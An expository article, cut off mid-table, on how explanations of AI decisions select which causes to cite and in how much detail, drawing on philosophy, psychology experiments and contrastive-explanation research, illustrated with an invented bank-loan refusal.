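# Which causes an AI system should cite when explaining its behaviour, and in how much detail

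## What does selecting a cause mean?

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour is an account of why the system produced a particular output, for example why a bank's model turned down an application or why a classifier labelled a photograph as a spider. Research on producing these explanations is called explainable AI. Most explanations name causes, and every output has more causes than anyone could list. A lending model's refusal depends on what the applicant wrote on the form, her repayment record, the past loans in the training data, the engineers' choice of what the model should predict, whoever set the cut-off score, and the power supply to the data centre, but the bank will mention one or two of these in its letter to the applicant.

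Causal selection means choosing one or a few causes to cite from all those that contributed to an outcome. The cognitive scientists Quillien and Lucas (2023) use the term only when people already know that every candidate had some influence. A mechanic who cannot yet tell whether the battery or the starter motor has failed is still trying to find the cause, which is a different problem.

### Why no explanation is complete

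The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. An explanation can't give the whole history because it is too large. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis wrote that in the world as we know it, the only open question about such histories is whether they are "infinite or merely enormous".

Even the events in a very short story can have many causes. For an experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs in which a Mr Jones drives home, in one version by an unusual route to enjoy the view along the beach. He goes through a yellow light, and a teenager who has taken drugs drives a truck into his car and kills him. Another psychologist, Denis Hilton, later drew the story's causal chain as a diagram. Miller (2018) reports in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that the diagram contains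 over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant to the accident. People who explain the death cite only a few of these causes, according to Hilton because the full chain is often too large for anyone to take in.

An explanation can leave out causes and still be true, so truth alone cannot settle which causes to cite. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagined four people explaining the same road death. The physician cites multiple haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defective brake, and the town planner tall shrubs at the turning. All four can be right. In *Actual Causality*, the computer scientist Halpern describes a driver who concedes that it was pouring with rain and that he was drunk, but names the faulty brakes as the cause of his accident because he is suing the manufacturer. A lender that explains its own refusals also has an interest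 in which causes are cited.

### Finding, selecting and judging

Miller distinguishes three processes that the word "explaining" tends to conflate. Someone works out what contributed to the event, someone chooses which contributors to mention, and the person who receives the explanation then judges whether it is good.

Hilton's distinction between discounting and backgrounding shows why it helps to separate the first two processes. Suppose a house burns down and investigators suspect the wiring. If they then find a petrol can, the wiring becomes a less likely cause, so they discount it. Discounting is part of finding out what happened. Oxygen was certainly a cause of the fire, but houses that did not burn had oxygen too, so an explainer leaves it in the background and doesn't mention it. The third process is separate because a true and well-chosen cause may still leave the listener dissatisfied,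 for instance if she already knew about it.

Not every psychologist separates identifying causes from choosing which to cite. Morris and colleagues, quoted in Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?*, propose that a single mental process gives every factor a graded rating. In a forest fire, the colour of a camper's shirt would get zero, the oxygen a small rating and the match a large one. Woodward replies with a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. We judge that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, regardless of which of them throws rocks more often. Experiments with simulated collisions support this, with participants rating the event that got there first at the top of the scale and the one it pre-empted at zero. How common a factor is does affect which of several real contributors people prefer to cite. Woodward's argument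 seems stronger, and the separation is useful to someone building a system however the mind works, because one piece of software can compute what contributed and another can choose what to say.

Miller complained that much of explainable AI stopped after the first process, attributing an output to causes. A program that only extracts and displays a causal chain leaves the user to make an explanation out of it. He also thought that finding the causes was in many cases the easiest part for a machine, because the underlying models make them accessible, and that there would be no uncertainty about the causes when a system explained its own decision. This is reasonable for a program that follows a few written rules, but much harder to believe of a large neural network, because its engineers can read every number inside it without knowing which ones mattered. Whether language models cite the actual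 causes of their behaviour has to be tested by experiment.

### From Mill to machine learning

The modern selection problem comes from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions it depended on, and that people have no scientific basis for singling out one of them as "the cause" in everyday speech. The philosopher Franklin-Hall recounts in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* that Mill thought this choice "capricious", since people mostly leave out whatever their listeners will take for granted.

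Lawyers could not leave it there, because liability often turns on the difference between a cause and a mere condition. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state that difference in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Their stock example is a fire that people put down to a dropped cigarette and never to the oxygen in the air. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, boils their account down to three requirements. A factor without which the event would not have happened counts as a cause if

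- it is either a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition;
- where it is a condition, it is abnormal from the point of view of the person asking;
- no later act or abnormal event takes over from it, as when one man's cigarette sets fire to some bracken and a second man pours petrol on the dying flames.

Under the second requirement, the cause can depend on who is asking. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while the World Food authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves. The peasant treats the lack of reserves as normal and the drought as exceptional, and the authority does the opposite.

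The philosopher Lipton thought the account was an advance but too narrow, because it leaves out causes that are neither voluntary acts nor unusual, such as the sunshine that warms a rock or the pneumonia that kills an old man. His more fundamental objection was that the drought would still explain the famine if droughts came every year, and the empty granaries would still explain it if no government kept reserves. If he is right, disagreement about what is abnormal isn't why people with different interests pick different causes.

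Germund Hesslow offered another reason in 1988. He argued that people want to know why one object differs from some others, and that the relevant causes are the ones that make the difference. If the objects of comparison change, so does the relevant cause. Hesslow also observed that people tend to select causes in similar ways, which would be odd if the choice were arbitrary.

Many philosophers continued to think that selecting one cause over others was arbitrary, or at least not worth a theory. In 1973, Lewis declined to discuss what he called "principles of invidious discrimination" among causes. Woodward considers this attitude an exaggeration at best, because psychologists have found regular patterns in which causes people select, and these patterns often serve a purpose, such as showing where one could usefully intervene next time. He agrees with Lewis, however, that whether something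 was a cause at all is a separate question from whether people select it.

Very little of this had reached AI by 2017. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers that were on topic, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only one based its method on such research. Of the 14 that had something to evaluate, ten evaluated it without data from studies of human behaviour. The sample is tiny, and Miller and colleagues offered it only as an illustration, but it supported their claim that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves.

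Miller's review was the turning point. He first circulated it in 2017, revised it in 2018 and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings from them:

- People ask why one thing happened rather than another.
- They expect a selection of causes, and the selection is biased in ways that psychologists can describe.
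- Citing a cause satisfies them more than citing a probability.
- Explaining is a social act, which depends on what the explainer thinks the listener believes.

Miller knew of no study in AI that had used the human biases described in the second finding to choose among causes. The review set an agenda and did not test anything on users of AI. Most of its evidence concerns how people explain accidents, physical events and one another's conduct. Miller argues that the results carry over to AI because people readily apply the same concepts to artificial things. For example, viewers of a 1944 film of moving triangles and a circle attributed intentions and emotions to the shapes. This makes it plausible that the results apply to AI, but that needs checking case by case.

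### A refused loan

The calculations from here on use an invented case. Ana applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's model refuses her. She missed a payment eight months ago, and yesterday she asked for a large loan. Of all applicants, 1 in 10 has missed a payment and 4 in 10 ask for a large loan. The two facts are independent, meaning that people who have missed a payment ask for large loans as often as people who have not. The model follows one of two rules. Under Rule A, it refuses only if both facts hold. Under Rule B, it refuses if either holds.

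| Missed a payment | Asked for a large loan | Applicants per 1,000 | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes (Ana) | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 60 | Approve | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 360 | Approve | Refuse |
| No | No | 540 | Approve | Approve |

Rule A therefore refuses 40 applicants in every 1,000 and Rule B refuses 460. Ana is in the top row, so she gets the same answer under both rules.

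Each rule, together with the facts it refers to, forms a *causal model*, which is a set of variables and equations that give the values of some variables in terms of others. Here, M is 1 if the applicant missed a payment, L is 1 if she asked for a large loan, and R is 1 if the model refuses. Each is 0 otherwise. Rule A is R = M × L, and Rule B is R = 1 − (1 − M)(1 − L). Each equation determines R from M and L, whose values come from outside the causal model.

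An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, without changing the equations, so that we can see what follows. This differs from observing that the variable has that value. In a real bank, a clerk who notices that someone has asked for a small loan might learn something about her income, whereas typing a smaller sum into Ana's form changes the sum and whatever depends on it but provides no new information about Ana.

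A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. "Had Ana asked for less, the model would have approved her" is true under Rule A but false under Rule B, where the missed payment alone is enough for a refusal. People seem to consider such alternatives when they judge causes. In an experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of people watching two balls collide and found that their gaze followed the path one ball would have taken without the collision. The obvious test is whether the outcome would have occurred without the factor, but it does not always give a usable answer. By this test, both of Ana's facts are causes under Rule A, but neither is under Rule B, because either one alone would have led to a refusal. Lipton leaves such cases aside when he sketches Hart and Honoré's account, but a system that has to compute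 causes must handle them.

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Suppose a clerk tells Ana that the bank refused her because her income is irregular, but the model did not use her income. The explanation is unfaithful but plausible, and Ana may well believe it, since banks do worry about irregular income. Miller makes a related distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it, which means showing that it was a good one. He allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be preferable if the aim is to get people to act in a beneficial way, though an applicant deciding what to do next would have reason to object.

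Suppose the bank uses Rule A and can cite only one cause in its letter. The refusal needed both the missed payment and the large request, so the causal model doesn't favour either. The criteria people use to select a cause do, but different criteria favour different causes. Abnormality, or how far a cause departs from what is usual or from what a rule prescribes, favours the missed payment. It is four times rarer than a large request, and it broke an obligation, whereas anyone may ask for a large loan. Recency favours the amount, which Ana chose yesterday. Controllability also favours the amount, because she can ask for less tomorrow but can do nothing about a payment she missed eight months ago.

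Miller and colleagues list recent, abnormal and controllable events as the ones people tend to imagine undoing, but do not say which property takes priority when they conflict. Woodward notes a similar conflict in a footnote. The rarer cause is often easier to change, but lightning is rare and nobody can do much about it. Ana's missed payment is also rare and hard to do anything about.

Choosing between the payment and the amount settles only part of what goes in the letter. Franklin-Hall distinguishes a "horizontal" choice, of which causes to cite, from a "vertical" choice, of how much detail to describe them in. An ecologist may explain a large fox population by a spring boom in rabbits without tracking individual rabbits. If a fire broke out in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, we would cite the oxygen but not list its molecules. Similarly, if the bank cites the missed payment,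 it must still decide whether to write "your credit history", "a payment you missed eight months ago", or the date and sum of the payment and the weight the model gave it.

Philosophers have mostly treated the vertical choice as having a right answer and the horizontal one as a matter of convenience. Franklin-Hall thinks it is a mistake to handle them separately. On her account, a good explanation balances making the outcome secure against keeping its content small, and this trade-off removes both background conditions and needless detail. Replacing "a large loan" with the exact sum Ana asked for would add content without making the refusal more secure, because the model would have refused her any other large sum too.

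## How does the question asked decide which causes matter?

Under Rule A, the bank could truthfully cite either the missed payment or the size of the loan. Ana can narrow the answer to one cause by asking a more specific question. If she asks "Why did you refuse me when you approved my sister, who wanted the same amount?", the bank should cite the missed payment. If she asks "Why did you refuse me when you approved me last month for less?", it should cite the size of the loan.

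Contrastive questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?" P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the *foil*, the alternative the asker compares it with. People often leave the foil unsaid. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", which might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael do it". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

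### The Difference Condition

Lipton's Difference Condition requires the answer to a contrastive question to cite a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". In Ana's case, the answer must cite something that helped cause the bank to refuse her application and has no counterpart in the application it approved.

| Application the bank approved | Missed a payment | Large loan | Causes of Ana's refusal with no counterpart |
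|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister's, for the same amount | No | Yes | Missed payment |
| Ana's own last month, for less | Yes | No | Large loan |
| A neighbour's, with a clean record and a small loan | No | No | Both |

The neighbour's application shows that a contrast doesn't always narrow the answer to one cause. Rule A approves 960 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom 360 resemble the sister, 60 resemble Ana last month and 540 resemble the neighbour. So if the bank may choose the comparison, it can also choose the cause. Under Rule B, every approved applicant resembles the neighbour, so no comparison with a real approved applicant could separate the two causes.

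The closer the foil is to the fact, the more causes a contrast rules out. Miller describes an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by five features: legs, stinger, number of eyes, compound eyes and wings. In his simplified table, a fly and a beetle differ only in the number of eyes, so the answer to "Why a fly rather than a beetle?" cites only that feature. A spider and a beetle differ in every feature except the stinger, so an explanation could cite any of the other four. Lipton held that a contrastive question is sensible only if the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, because otherwise we don't know where to begin.

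The vaguest foil is that P did not happen. Lipton argued that explaining why P rather than not-P amounts to giving all the causes of P. Ana's case supports this. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the answer again includes both her record and the size of the loan, because either a clean record or a smaller loan would have brought approval.

On a rival view, some causes are explanatory by nature. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton considers the suggestion that a spark explains a fire and the oxygen doesn't because the spark is a change and the oxygen is a standing condition. By that rule, an explanation to Ana would always cite yesterday's request rather than a payment that has been on her record for months. But her sister made the same request, so citing it doesn't answer Ana's question about her sister.

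Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't think every why-question has a foil. They recognise three sorts of contrast: between two properties of one thing (refused rather than approved), between two things (Ana and her sister) and between two times (this month and last). But they also recognise plain questions about a single fact, which people typically ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken causal chain. An engineer who wants to know how the bank's software arrives at any refusal might be asking a plain question, while an applicant who expected a loan is almost certainly asking a contrastive one.

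### The contrast in a causal model

Miller later restated the Difference Condition for causal models. On his account, the answer to a contrastive question is a pair of different values of the same variable or variables. One value helps to cause the fact, and the other helps to cause the foil. (A later section gives the exact definition of an actual cause.) The account covers two kinds of question:

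- *Two real cases.* Ana has M = 1 and her sister has M = 0. The first value helped to cause a refusal and the second an approval, so the pair answers the question. L is 1 for both sisters and drops out.
- *One real case and one imagined outcome.* If Ana asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, nobody else's application supplies the second value. The system has to find it by intervention, for instance by setting M to 0 and checking that Rule A then approves her.

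This makes "corresponding event" precise, since a value corresponds to another value of the same variable. But the answer can then be only as good as the choice of variables. If the bank had replaced Rule A with Rule B since last month, Ana might need to hear about the rule itself, but a model containing only M and L has no variable for it.

### Leaving out what the listener knows

A cause can satisfy the Difference Condition and still be pointless to mention. Hilton argued that explaining is a kind of conversation and follows the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk: say what you believe to be true, say as much as is needed and no more, be relevant, and be clear. An explainer who follows these rules omits causes the listener already knows.

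Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight. Participants had to explain the assault to someone they were told knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. According to Miller, participants chose causes they believed the listener didn't know about, and their explanations differed depending on what the listener knew.

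Listeners also rely on these rules. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme, apparently because people assumed that anything they were told must matter. The effect disappeared when participants in a later experiment were told that the facts had been picked at random. If a bank's letter to Ana includes irrelevant details such as her postcode and occupation, she may therefore conclude that they counted against her.

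Halpern and Pearl turned the rule about known causes into a formal definition. They represent what the listener knows as the set of situations she considers possible, and an explanation as information that rules some of these out until she can identify the cause. If Ana knows Rule A and the amount she asked for but thinks her payment arrived on time, she only needs to be told that it did not. More often, an applicant knows the facts about herself but not the rule, and a program that left out every fact she already knew would give her an empty explanation. Halpern and Pearl's definition covers this case because an explanation may describe the causal model as well as the values in it. If Ana did not know the rule, she would need to be told that the bank refuses large loans to people who have missed a payment.

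### A foil as a filter

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) built these ideas into software that acts on its own. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses actions by working through a tree of goals and plans. At some points in the tree it must do everything listed, and at others it picks one option. Its "beliefs" are conditions that are true or false, its "desires" are goals in the tree, and its "valuings" are preferences between options.

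Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches coffee. It can go to the kitchen, where coffee is free but it needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can also use the machine in Ann's office if Ann is there, or pay at a shop. Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. A user asks why it picked up its own card.

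The method for answering a plain why-question, which Winikoff and others had developed earlier, collects three sorts of factor:

1. the goals that the action served;
2. the conditions that made the action possible, and the failed conditions that ruled out other options;
3. the preferences that decided between options that were still open.

For the card, this yields six factors. Suppose the user asks why the agent took its own card *instead of the colleague's*. The program finds the lowest common ancestor in the tree of the action and the foil (taking the colleague's card), which is the choice between cards. It drops any goal or condition above both, along with the reasons for choices made higher up. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the Gricean ground that someone who asks about this action accepts the earlier ones.

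| Factor | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants kitchen coffee | No | Either card serves this goal |
| A staff card is available | No | Kitchen coffee needs this whichever card the agent uses |
| Ann is not in her office | No | This bears on where to get coffee |
| The agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This bears on where to get coffee |
| Its own card is available | Yes | Only this option needs it |
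| It prefers its own card to the colleague's | Yes | This decides between the two cards |

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation exceeded ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed at roughly the same length however long the full one grew. A contrastive explanation can't be longer than the full one, because it is made by filtering factors out, but the levelling-off matters for agents with large plans. The comparison assumed that the foil was available to the program.

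### Do people do better with the shorter answer?

Winikoff then recruited people online and analysed 104 of 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or answered the questions about trust inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none.

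Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant. In two of the six scenarios, people given contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly. They felt they understood it better in only one scenario, which could easily be chance given six tests. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ.

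However, neither kind of explanation raised trust significantly above its level in the group that got no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues of a health app for children with type 1 diabetes, in which explanations made users less likely to follow the app's recommendations, perhaps because they repeated things the users knew. The pancake robot's full explanation for flipping a pancake includes "I want to make pancakes", which participants had already been told.

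People shown both versions side by side preferred the full explanation in these same two scenarios, preferred the contrastive version in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. The wording of the explanations, given in the longer version of the paper, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), suggests why they preferred the full explanation in the first two. When the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, its contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." Because the foil was tossing the pancake, which few people would have thought of, the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready. In the other scenario, a drone with a low battery has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it was not yet at the station, which answers "Why didn't you charge?" Most people would surely want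 to know why it wasn't guiding the rescuer, but the filter had removed the reason, the low battery.

I would not lean heavily on the trust scores for the drone.

In two of the study's three scenarios, the printed full explanation mentions a task to guide the rescuer, although the drone's job was to deliver supplies. A mistake like that could lower trust regardless of the explanation's length. The study also used only systems that behaved properly. More trust is an improvement for such systems, but an explanation of a system that had gone wrong would be at fault if it raised trust.

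### When nobody states the foil

The bank's letter has to explain the decision before Ana asks about it, and many users of AI systems type only "why?", so the system has to guess the foil. Tone of voice, gestures and eye movements may reveal it. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default, so that a patient whom a program diagnoses with glaucoma is compared with typical people who don't have it. For Ana, the normal case is an applicant with a clean record and a small request, the most common type in the table of applicants, and both of her causes are still relevant in that comparison.

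Winikoff's program lists every valid foil, meaning roughly every first step the agent could have taken instead, so it doesn't have to guess which one the user means. It keeps any factor that is relevant to at least one foil. The combined explanation covers whichever valid foil the user meant, but it can be long. In the coffee example, the valid foils include going to the shop as well as taking the colleague's card. Explaining why the agent didn't go to the shop requires all six factors under Winikoff's definitions, so the combined explanation is no shorter than the full one.

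The definition of a valid foil can also be too strict. Once the agent has its card, walking to the kitchen is the next step in its plan, so the program finds no valid foil for it and the union is empty. But a user who asks "Why are you going to the kitchen?" may well be wondering why the agent isn't going to the shop instead.

Winikoff advises letting users state the foil themselves. Asking also takes users' time, so it makes sense to ask only when the likely foils lead to different answers and covering them all would take too long. The pancake robot could reply "Instead of what?", or offer a choice between "instead of waiting" and "instead of tossing it". The bank has less need to ask, because Ana's likely questions involve only two causes between them. Its letter could say that the missed payment counted against her only because the loan was large, which answers both the question about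 her sister and the one about last month.

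## Why do people single out unusual causes?

If Ana hasn't said what she is comparing her refusal with, and the bank's letter has room for only one cause, the bank could cite the one that most people would pick. Psychologists have studied this choice since the early 1980s and have found that people often pick whatever was unusual, but in some situations do the opposite. People would probably cite the missed payment under Rule A and the large loan under Rule B.

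Some early evidence came from Kahneman and Tversky's story about Mr Jones, who dies in a crash on his way home. Some participants read that he had taken an unusual route at his usual time, and others that he had left work unusually early and taken his usual route. They then completed a sentence beginning "If only". Each group was more likely than the other to change the detail that was unusual in its version. Participants tended to replace something unusual with something ordinary and rarely did the reverse.

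In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas mention work by Mandel showing that the events people most easily imagine undone aren't always the ones they judge most important as causes. In 1986, Hilton and Slugoski proposed the abnormal conditions focus model to explain how people choose which cause to cite. In this model, people consider all the conditions that the outcome needed and cite the one that departs from what they know to be normal, which is why they don't cite oxygen when something catches fire.

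An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a story from earlier research on broken rules. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem. They were less inclined to say so when the rules allowed professors to take pens, although professors took them just as often. Roxborough and Cumby tested a version in which the rule-breaking was common and the permitted act was rare. Professors had always taken pens against the rules, and assistants had never taken any before, although they were allowed to. Most participants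 still picked the professor.

How much credit people give a cause also depends on how unusual the other cause was. Kominsky and colleagues asked people about Alex, who wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. The coin's odds never changed, but people gave it more credit when the dice had to beat 2, which is almost certain, than when they had to beat 11.

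### Two theories of the choice

Two theories explain these patterns with formulas. Both assume people judge causes by imagining other ways the situation could have gone, but they differ on what people do with these imagined cases.

Icard and colleagues proposed the *necessity-sufficiency model*, in which people check two things. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, with everything else as it was. It is sufficient to the extent that it would still have produced the outcome if other conditions had been different. Someone who imagines the cause being absent checks whether it was necessary, and someone who imagines it being present checks whether it was sufficient. The strength K of a cause C is the average of the two, weighted by how often people imagine each case:

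K = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is the probability of imagining that C happens. Icard and colleagues assume that it is higher for common events and for events that follow the rules, but they leave open how the two combine. Ana's case is simple enough to work out from frequencies alone:

- *Rule A.* Both facts were necessary, so each has a necessity of 1. A missed payment leads to a refusal only if the loan is also large, so its sufficiency is 0.4, and its strength is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. For the large loan, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.
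- *Rule B.* Neither fact was necessary and each is sufficient alone, so the strength of each is simply P(C). The missed payment scores 0.1 and the large loan 0.4.

The other theory is the *counterfactual effect size model*, which Quillien proposed in 2020. Quillien and Lucas combined it with a rule, taken from earlier work by Lucas and Kemp, for which possibilities people imagine. According to this rule, people favour possibilities that are both likely and close to what happened:

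SP(x) = s·δ(x) + (1 − s)·Pr(x)

The sampling propensity, SP(x), is the probability of imagining that a variable has the value x. Pr(x) is the ordinary probability of that value, and δ(x) is 1 if the variable actually had that value and 0 if it did not. The stability, s, is a number between 0 and 1. In effect, for each variable separately, people keep the actual value with probability s and otherwise draw a new one according to how common each value is.

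With s = 0.5, the probability of imagining that Ana missed a payment is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the probability of imagining that she asked for a large loan is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. So of 1,000 imagined applications, 550 include a missed payment and 700 include a large loan. The bank's rule then determines the decision in each.

On this theory, the strength of a cause is its correlation with the outcome across the imagined cases. To calculate this in Ana's case, we first take the refusal rate among imagined applications that have the fact and subtract the rate among those that don't. Then we multiply the difference by the standard deviation of the fact divided by the standard deviation of the refusal. The standard deviation measures how much each varies across the imagined cases.

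| Rule and fact | Refusals with the fact | Refusals without it | Difference | Ratio of standard deviations | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, missed payment | 70% | 0% | 0.70 | 1.022 | 0.72 |
| A, large loan | 55% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.942 | 0.52 |
| B, missed payment | 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 1.456 | 0.44 |
| B, large loan | 100% | 55% | 0.45 | 1.341 | 0.60 |

Under Rule A, most of the imagined applicants want a large loan, so the decision depends mainly on whether they have missed a payment. Under Rule B, a missed payment makes less difference, because the bank would refuse 70% of the applicants with clean records anyway.

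Setting s to 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the best-fitting value in Quillien and Lucas's experiments was 0.73. With that value, the missed payment scores 0.75 and the loan 0.58 under Rule A, while under Rule B the missed payment scores 0.36 and the loan 0.46. In Ana's case, the order under each rule is the same for any s below 1, because the missed payment is always less likely to be imagined than the loan.

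The calculation is this simple only because the two facts are independent. If low income made people both miss payments and ask for large loans, a plain correlation would mix the effects of the two facts. The full version of the theory avoids this by intervening on one fact at a time in each imagined case.

### Experiments on the reversal

Icard and colleagues predicted from their formula that people would prefer the more normal cause when either cause alone would have been enough. They knew of no earlier work that had considered this, and two experiments confirmed their prediction. In one of their stories, a bug deletes some emails if anyone logs in to a computer. Two employees log in at the same moment, one with permission and one without. People judged the employee with permission more of a cause of the deletion.

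Gerstenberg and Icard found the same reversal with moving objects. In their video clips, two balls roll towards a third, and each must first get past a block. One block lets balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. When both balls were needed to knock the third through a gate, participants cited the ball that had been unlikely to get past its block. When one ball was enough, they cited the ball that had been likely to. People's preference for citing recent events over earlier ones also reverses when either event would have been enough.

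The reversal is hard to explain if people call something a cause because they want to blame someone, since the employee without permission is surely the more blameworthy of the two. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, tested the blame explanation by asking about outcomes that had not happened yet. They told 275 people either that balls were not supposed to collide or that a paddle was not supposed to move as it did. They then showed them videos of the balls and paddle, stopping each video before a ball reached the goal. People more often said that whatever had broken the rule *would* cause the ball to reach the goal, although there was nobody to blame and nothing had gone wrong yet. The effect was much weaker in one of the three videos, where people usually chose the paddle's movement whichever rule they had read. After a later experiment,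 Henne and colleagues concluded that such differences between videos probably arose because people prefer to cite recent events as causes. Blame may still influence people when a person is at fault, but it can't be the whole explanation.

A program that always cites the rarest input would therefore match people's choices under Rule A but not under Rule B. To match them under both rules, it has to take into account how the inputs combine.

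### Which theory fits better?

Both theories rank Ana's two causes in the same order, and they agree in most of the simple cases psychologists have studied. To distinguish the theories, Quillien and Lucas designed games of chance with more than two causes. Participants learned a game by playing it, then watched someone else win and rated how much each successful draw had caused the win, on a scale from 1 to 9.

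In the first game, the player draws a ball from each of four urns and needs at least three coloured balls to win. Two urns contain one coloured ball in ten, and the other two contain nine in ten. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts that people will favour the likely draws here. Participants instead favoured the unlikely ones, with an average rating of 6.45 against 5.35, as the effect size model predicts. Only 37 people took part in this study, but the later ones were much larger.

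The second game had three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% chances of a coloured ball, and the player needed two coloured balls to win. When the player drew three coloured balls, people rated the 50% draw highest (6.52), followed by the 5% draw (5.52) and the 95% draw (5.12). The necessity-sufficiency model wrongly predicts the highest rating for the 95% draw. The effect size model correctly predicts it for the 50% draw, because in many imagined rounds the player succeeds with the 95% urn and fails with the 5% urn, so the result depends on the 50% urn.

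Quillien and Lucas then kept the rules and odds the same but changed what happened in the round, so that the player missed the 95% draw and won with the other two. People now rated the 5% draw above the 50% draw, by 7.65 to 6.36. They must therefore have been imagining cases close to the actual round. If they had imagined cases based on the odds alone (s = 0), the change would have made no difference.

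In a pinball game, the top flipper sent the ball to one of two lower flippers. People rated the top flipper's contribution much lower when the unused lower flipper was pointing at a winning bucket (4.95 against 7.11), since the player would have won either way. They also rated it slightly lower when the unused flipper only tended to point at the bucket (5.91 against 6.10). Both theories predict the first effect, but only the effect size model predicts the second.

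The effect size model has the better record so far, mainly because of the games with more than two causes, but some evidence favours the necessity-sufficiency model. In another of Quillien and Lucas's studies, the necessity-sufficiency model matched the average ratings better, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80. It also implies that when an outcome needs two factors, one factor's abnormality should matter more if the other is abnormal too. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports robust evidence of this interaction in studies of moral rules, with 1,000 people, and of things failing to work as they should, with 3,000. Quillien and Lucas also point out that they tested only one version of the necessity-sufficiency model, using definitions of necessity and sufficiency that Icard and colleagues had only suggested.

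### What listeners learn from a cited cause

People may select causes partly to tell each other which factors would produce the outcome again in other circumstances. Oxygen rarely leads to a fire by itself, so knowing it was present doesn't help anyone predict the next fire. If people select causes in a consistent way, listeners can also infer facts the speaker left out from the cause the speaker cited.

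*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives the example of Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which. Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" The flatmate can infer that anatomy was her weak subject, because people cite the unlikely cause when both are needed. In experiments, Kirfel and colleagues found that people make this inference. They also found that people who know how normal the cited cause was use this to infer whether the outcome needed both causes or only one.

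Ana might reason in the same way if she knows that missed payments are rarer than requests for large loans but doesn't know the bank's rule. If the bank tells her it refused her because of the missed payment, she could infer that both facts were needed for the refusal. If it tells her the reason was the large loan, she could infer that either fact was enough, and that asking for less would be pointless. Under Rule A, this would be a serious mistake. But she might equally take the second explanation as a hint to ask for less, so the bank should say outright whether it would have approved a smaller loan.

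*Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations* (Navarre, Konuk and colleagues, 2024) tested whether selected causes help people work out a hidden rule. The 298 participants saw ten draws from four urns and the result of each. The hidden rule was that the player won by drawing a coloured ball either from urn C or from both A and D. One group saw only the draws and results. A second group also received an explanation of each result, citing the cause that both formal theories ranked highest. A third group received explanations citing other causes that had contributed. Everyone then predicted the result of all 16 possible draws.

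| Explanations given | Average correct predictions out of 16 |
|---|---|
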